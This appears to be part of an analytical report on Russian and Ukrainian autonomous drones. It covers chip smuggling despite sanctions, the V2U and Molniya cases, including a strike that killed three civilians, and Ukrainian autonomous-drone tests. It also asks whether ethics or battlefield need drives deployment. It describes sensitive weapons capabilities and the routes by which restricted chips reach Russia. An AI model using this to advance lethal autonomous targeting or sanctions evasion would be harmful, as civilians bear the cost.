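Russia's drones depend heavily on foreign electronics. In a database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons, published by Ukrainian military intelligence, Bondar identified 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US-based companies accounted for more than half of them, including about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent, although China has become the main route for restricted chips into Russia.

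These figures don't measure how many autonomous weapons Russia has. Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI, and a drone may use such a chip for something simpler. Ukraine also has an interest in tighter sanctions, though the markings on a chip are fairly easy to check.

Russia is also short of the large computers used to train AI. The government aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. It also wants 15,500 AI specialists to graduate each year by then, up from 3,048 in 2022. Russia does not plan to compete in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, even if it meets both targets. Its developers instead adapt models that anyone can download and modify, such as Llama and Mistral from Western companies and Qwen and DeepSeek from Chinese ones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping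 Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Bondar's earlier paper, identifies processing human language as a particular weakness of Russia's own AI.

This weakness matters much less for a drone than for a chatbot. Jamming can cut a drone off from any distant computer, so its AI has to run on a chip small and light enough for it to carry. A small model trained to recognise vehicles fits on such a chip, and building such a model doesn't require a frontier laboratory. Dubow (2026) argues in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Russia has become a leader in applying machine learning to war by investing in narrow uses like this, though it still lags in frontier models.

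### Garages and smuggled parts

Kronshtadt's decline was not typical of the Russian drone industry. Bondar also describes a loose network of civilian engineers and volunteers, the "people's VPK" (the Russian abbreviation for the military-industrial complex), who designed and built drones in garages. They worked closely with soldiers at the front and could quickly change designs that failed. When a design succeeded, as the cheap Molniya drone did, the state paid to produce it in quantity. Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, told military correspondents that he was fully satisfied with such "garage-level" work.

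Volunteers also trained drone operators. Mikhail Filippov, an entrepreneur, founded Project Archangel in 2022 with a small group of engineers. Thousands of people took courses lasting two or three months at its training centres, which spread to about 20 Russian cities and occupied Ukraine. In August 2025 the project agreed to help Kalashnikov, the established manufacturer that made the Uran-9, choose designs by independent developers for mass production.

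Civilian business has been another source of software. ZALA Aero, a company linked to Kalashnikov, sells drones that use AI to inspect energy infrastructure and detect fires. An operator of its Lancet attack drone told an interviewer that he could switch on an AI aid called "Ira" for the final approach. ZALA's civilian software is called IRRA, and Bondar infers that the two are the same. A similar name is weak evidence, but the inference is plausible because reusing the software would save the company money.

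Sanctions have not stopped the supply of parts. The American chipmaker Nvidia suspended sales in Russia, but its small Jetson computers have turned up in several Russian drones. Such electronics are hard to control because they have many civilian uses and are sold worldwide. By 2024 India had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia after China, and the shipments included servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* (Tucker, 2026) reported in September that Russia was also using American-built AI for drones, and that the Trump administration was not acting on AI companies' warnings.

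Russia could therefore put simple AI into large numbers of drones without solving the problems that Zysk and Bendett described. This is the best evidence for the second premise. But it gives Russia no obvious lead over the West, because Western armies can buy the same chips legally and download the same models.

### Bendett's later view

In late 2025 Bendett updated his assessment in an interview with Jacobsen, in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*. His emphasis had changed most on sanctions. In 2024 he had stressed the obstacles they created, but now he called Russia's ability to obtain chips and other components "quite resilient". He said goods reached Russia through places including Turkey, the Gulf states, India and several former Soviet countries.

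His view of autonomy had changed less. He said both sides had reportedly used AI-enabled drones on a small scale, with people still overseeing the decision to attack. Humans still controlled most drones in both armies, and he had not seen fully autonomous swarms. He attributed this to the battlefield, where countermeasures are everywhere and small changes that a person would know how to handle can confuse an AI system. He mentioned the V2U, a Russian drone reported to use AI, but said that information about it came mainly from Ukrainian sources.

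Bendett also had less information than in 2021. Russia's defence ministry had announced a military AI centre in 2022, and he had heard nothing about it since. Russian articles on military AI had become superficial, and three-quarters of the text in some of them was about Western programmes. Analysts now must rely much more on what Ukraine reports about Russia.

In April 2026, Bondar concluded that Russia has probably used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. If that is right, Bendett's statements in the 2021 interview that every Russian drone works under constant supervision, and that the technology does not allow for anything more, are out of date, though he presented both as descriptions of the time. His comparison with the United States is less dated, since Russia still has much less money for AI research, and showpieces such as the Grom have stayed close to "rhetoric and future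 projections".

By then, however, Ukraine was a more useful comparison than the United States. In *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026), a Meduza podcast from November, Anna Nadibaidze of the University of Southern Denmark explained why Russia still trailed Ukraine in military AI, though it was no less of a threat.

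## What has the war in Ukraine shown?

Russia and Ukraine are fighting over the same ground, and each army jams the other's drones. But Ukraine is a democracy that depends on Western aid, so it has more reason than Russia to care what Western governments think of its conduct. If the third premise is right and ethical limits decide who fields autonomous weapons first, Russia should be clearly ahead of Ukraine.

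### Why jamming pushes both armies towards autonomy

Pilots steer most drones in this war by radio, so jamming can make the drones useless. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two ways around this problem.

A growing number of drones in Ukraine are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which works even when hills or distance would block a radio signal. But Bondar points out that the cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and cannot fly for as long.

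The other is to give the drone's software part of the pilot's job. Terminal guidance is the smallest step in that direction. The software on the Russian Molniya only tracks a moving shape that stands out from the background, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has this software, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Steckler cites an earlier CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes are still imprecise.

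Terminal guidance helps only once a person has seen the target. If jamming cuts the link earlier, the drone is wasted unless its software can find a target by itself, and a drone that can do this is an autonomous weapon. A commander who is losing drones to jamming therefore has a reason to want one, whatever their ethical views. Jamming does not make autonomous weapons inevitable, though, because drones can also be controlled by cable, and both armies use such drones.

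### The V2U

Bondar concludes in an April 2026 report that Russia has "likely" taken this step with the V2U, an attack drone with a range of roughly 40 to 60 km. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been communicating with them. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but they did have a computer that could run image-recognition software, reportedly trained to identify vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

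A missing modem shows that nobody was flying the drone, but not that the drone chose its own target. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates has no pilot either. The case for calling the V2U autonomous therefore rests on its software and behaviour. Bondar describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, although Bondar says this cannot be confirmed. The incident happened before the modems disappeared, so an operator may have been involved, which weakens it as evidence of autonomy.

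Bondar also finds that Russia "continues to iterate on its deployment despite resulting civilian casualties". This is probably the best evidence from the war that Russia's indifference to civilians affects how it develops autonomous weapons. The V2U's software reportedly relies only on contrast, shape and motion, so it could easily mistake civilians standing among parked cars for a military target. A more careful army might have kept such a drone away from inhabited places until it worked better, but Russia kept using it in combat while making changes.

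### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that this drone, a Molniya, had chosen its final target without a pilot.

The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that struck the city. According to Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), they found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

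Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because of the missing antennas and the Nvidia computers, and further investigation supported the suspicion, according to ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* ("Fully autonomous killer drone tested in Ukraine"). The computer's contents were not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

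They inferred from this that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose a target, probably propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

So the software did not select the three victims as targets. People sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city, and it crashed on the way. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said "Machines are making decisions to strike," but here a person had already decided to strike the petrol station, and the software was left to select what to hit there. That still goes beyond terminal guidance, because no operator had chosen the specific target or could call off the attack.

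Outsiders have checked some of this evidence. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its Jetson Orin model, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But the same computer can be used just for navigation. The code is better evidence of target selection, but the published description of it comes from the Ukrainian side. The newspaper also did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The inference is still reasonable, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the strike and says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

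Bondar told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. That seems to conflict with the April report, which had already linked civilian casualties to the V2U. Most likely, "casualties" included the wounded, and nobody had tied a particular death to a V2U known to be flying without an operator. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that these are believed to be the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Ukraine may have killed people this way two years earlier.

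### Ukraine's autonomous drones

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that Ukraine had tested ten quadcopters at the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator Mode", and that they had killed Russian soldiers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024.

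These drones were less restricted than the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, since they were to attack anything they found in a given area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Nobody could watch through their cameras or call them back. His company has not repeated the test.

The account comes from a man who sells drones, and Small Wars Journal treats it as unconfirmed. If it is true, Ukraine used an autonomous weapon to kill people about a year before the V2U incident of May 2025 and about two years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

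Ukraine has officially acknowledged its more recent tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until this summer, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, no deaths from the systems' attacks have been reported.

| Date | Drones | What reportedly happened | Who gave the account | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
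| Mid-2024 | Ukrainian | Ten quadcopters attacked whatever they found in an area near Chasiv Yar | A Ukrainian drone maker | Russian soldiers |
| May 2025 | Russian | Seven V2Us left their route and attacked vehicles and civilians | Bondar, citing earlier reports | None documented |
| October–November 2025 | Russian | V2Us flew with no means of contacting an operator | Bondar, citing Ukrainian examinations | None documented |
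| 6 July 2026 | Russian | A Molniya crashed on its way to pick a target at a petrol station | Ukrainian officials and experts | Three civilians |
| Summer 2026 | Ukrainian | Drones that select their own targets were on trial in Crimea | Fedorov | None |

Other Ukrainian drones are harder to classify. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they were using the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("It is already impossible to stop the development") reports that the drone's AI recognises a target from a stored set, locks on and guides the drone to it, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. Working without a pilot could mean that the software chooses the target, or only that it finishes an attack a person has begun. The same doubt applies to the Hornet, another AI-assisted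 drone that Ukraine has reportedly used.

A person still chooses the target for many weapons that news reports call autonomous. Fedorov announced in June that an interceptor drone had shot down a Russian attack drone in the Kharkiv region, with 95 percent of the process automated. But the operator selected the target on a screen before the software took over, as InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) explains.

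In September, the defence ministry tested software from seven companies for attacking moving ground targets and recommended buying six of the products. Шподарева (2026) reports the trials under the headline *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("Drones with AI find and destroy targets themselves"), although the ministry was testing terminal guidance.

Russian companies also overstate what their technology can do. ZALA Aero publicised a strike by its Lancet drone on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and Russian reports credited the Lancet's improved AI guidance. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way, judging by its flight path in the video.

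### How many are in use?

No public source gives a reliable count of either side's autonomous weapons. Bondar does not estimate how many V2Us Russia has, and the published accounts of the Ukrainian tests in Crimea do not give the number of drones involved.

Autonomous drones almost certainly make up a small share of those used in the war. Steckler says that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day and that the vast majority of drones in the war are far from autonomous. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which it would have little reason to do if software could do their job. Meduza reports that both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

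Both sides have gone beyond terminal guidance, but neither is known to have done so on a large scale. Ukraine has the earliest reported killing, while Russia's repeated use is better documented. Coordinated swarms are further off. In January 2026, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone AI, called claims about the state of swarming "overstated", even though the company would benefit from excitement about it.

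Dubow's view of Russia is more favourable. He writes that the Zaporizhzhia strike may have been the first time Russia used a drone whose onboard AI alone decided what to attack, and he treats it as a sign that investing in narrow uses of AI has made Russia a leader in military AI. He attributes Russia's lag in frontier AI partly to the annexation of Crimea in 2014, which cut Russian researchers off from colleagues abroad just as the field began to advance rapidly.

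Dubow is right that such a drone does not require frontier AI, but that also makes the strike weak evidence of a Russian lead. The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 each, and Ukraine may have used autonomous drones first. Dubow also attributes Russia's progress to its investment choices, an explanation that would hold even if Russia had the same scruples as everyone else.

### What slows the United States?

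The United States has more money than Russia or Ukraine and leads in frontier AI, and Directive 3000.09 lets it build autonomous weapons after a review. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, still finds eight kinds of barrier to fielding autonomous drones: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial weakness, testing, integration into units, and the time people take to approve military action.

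The technical problems affect every army. The best software for detecting objects performs about 30 percent worse on a computer small enough for a drone than in the laboratory. Drones also have difficulty telling a working vehicle from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian. Dust, smoke and decoys make this harder.

Other barriers are more specific to the Pentagon. In 2023 it launched the Replicator Initiative, which was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblade attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy rather than ethical constraints. The programme had no budget line of its own, so the armed services funded it and insisted on their usual contracts, and two offices managed the Switchblade.

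Cost is another barrier. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. Russia and Ukraine both use Chinese parts and have much cheaper labour.

Units may not want new technology even when it is ready. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames the delay on a lack of doctrine and training. Similarly, Ukrainian leaders at first resisted both small piloted attack drones and fibre-optic ones because they seemed low-tech, not because of ethical concerns, and Russia gained an early advantage.

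Steckler's eight barriers do include ethical and legal limits. Under politics, the study mentions the Google protests of 2018 and a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rules of engagement also take time to apply. Pilots recalled waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler expects human approval to keep slowing autonomous weapons in the near term.

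But Steckler does not measure how much delay each barrier causes, so the study cannot show that ethical limits delay the United States less than procurement does. It does show that the United States would be slow even without ethical limits, because it would still have to buy the drones, afford them and persuade units to use them. Steckler thinks that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most but not all of these barriers.

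Ukraine's experience supports that view. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new drone or ground robot. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler. That works for cheap, piloted drones, but an autonomous weapon that fails can kill the wrong people before anyone stops using it.

### Ruthlessness or need?

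The evidence so far allows two readings. The first is that Russia's tolerance of civilian deaths lets it test autonomous weapons sooner. It kept using the V2U after civilian casualties, and it tested the new Molniya in groups over a city, against a petrol station. A more careful army would have to learn the same things more slowly, on a range or at a part of the front without civilians. An army willing to test weapons this way may end up with better autonomous weapons, even if it was not the first to use one.

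On another reading, battlefield need explains why both sides turned to automation. Jamming made piloted drones unreliable, and both armies tried drones that needed no pilot, within about a year of each other. Ukraine did so despite its dependence on Western support. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. Ukrainians do discuss the moral question, then, but the discussion has not stopped the tests.

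Military need explains the timing better than ethical constraints do. The earliest reported use was Ukrainian, in a 2024 test, which would be surprising if ethical constraints had decided who went first. The United States, which is not under daily attack, is behind both countries even though its written rules on autonomous weapons are about as permissive as Russia's. This comparison is rough because the countries differ in many other ways, and the evidence for the 2024 test is one man's account. If that account is false, Russia was probably first, and the ethical explanation becomes considerably stronger.

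Ruthlessness better explains where the weapons are used. Ukraine's reported test in 2024 was against soldiers at the front, while Russia sent its drones into the city of Zaporizhzhia. But this difference is not purely ethical, since the civilians there are Ukrainian, and Ukraine would have good reason to keep an unreliable weapon away from them even if it had no scruples. Ukraine's tests in Crimea allow a fairer comparison, because civilians live there under Russian occupation, but Ukraine has published too little about those tests to show what precautions it takes.
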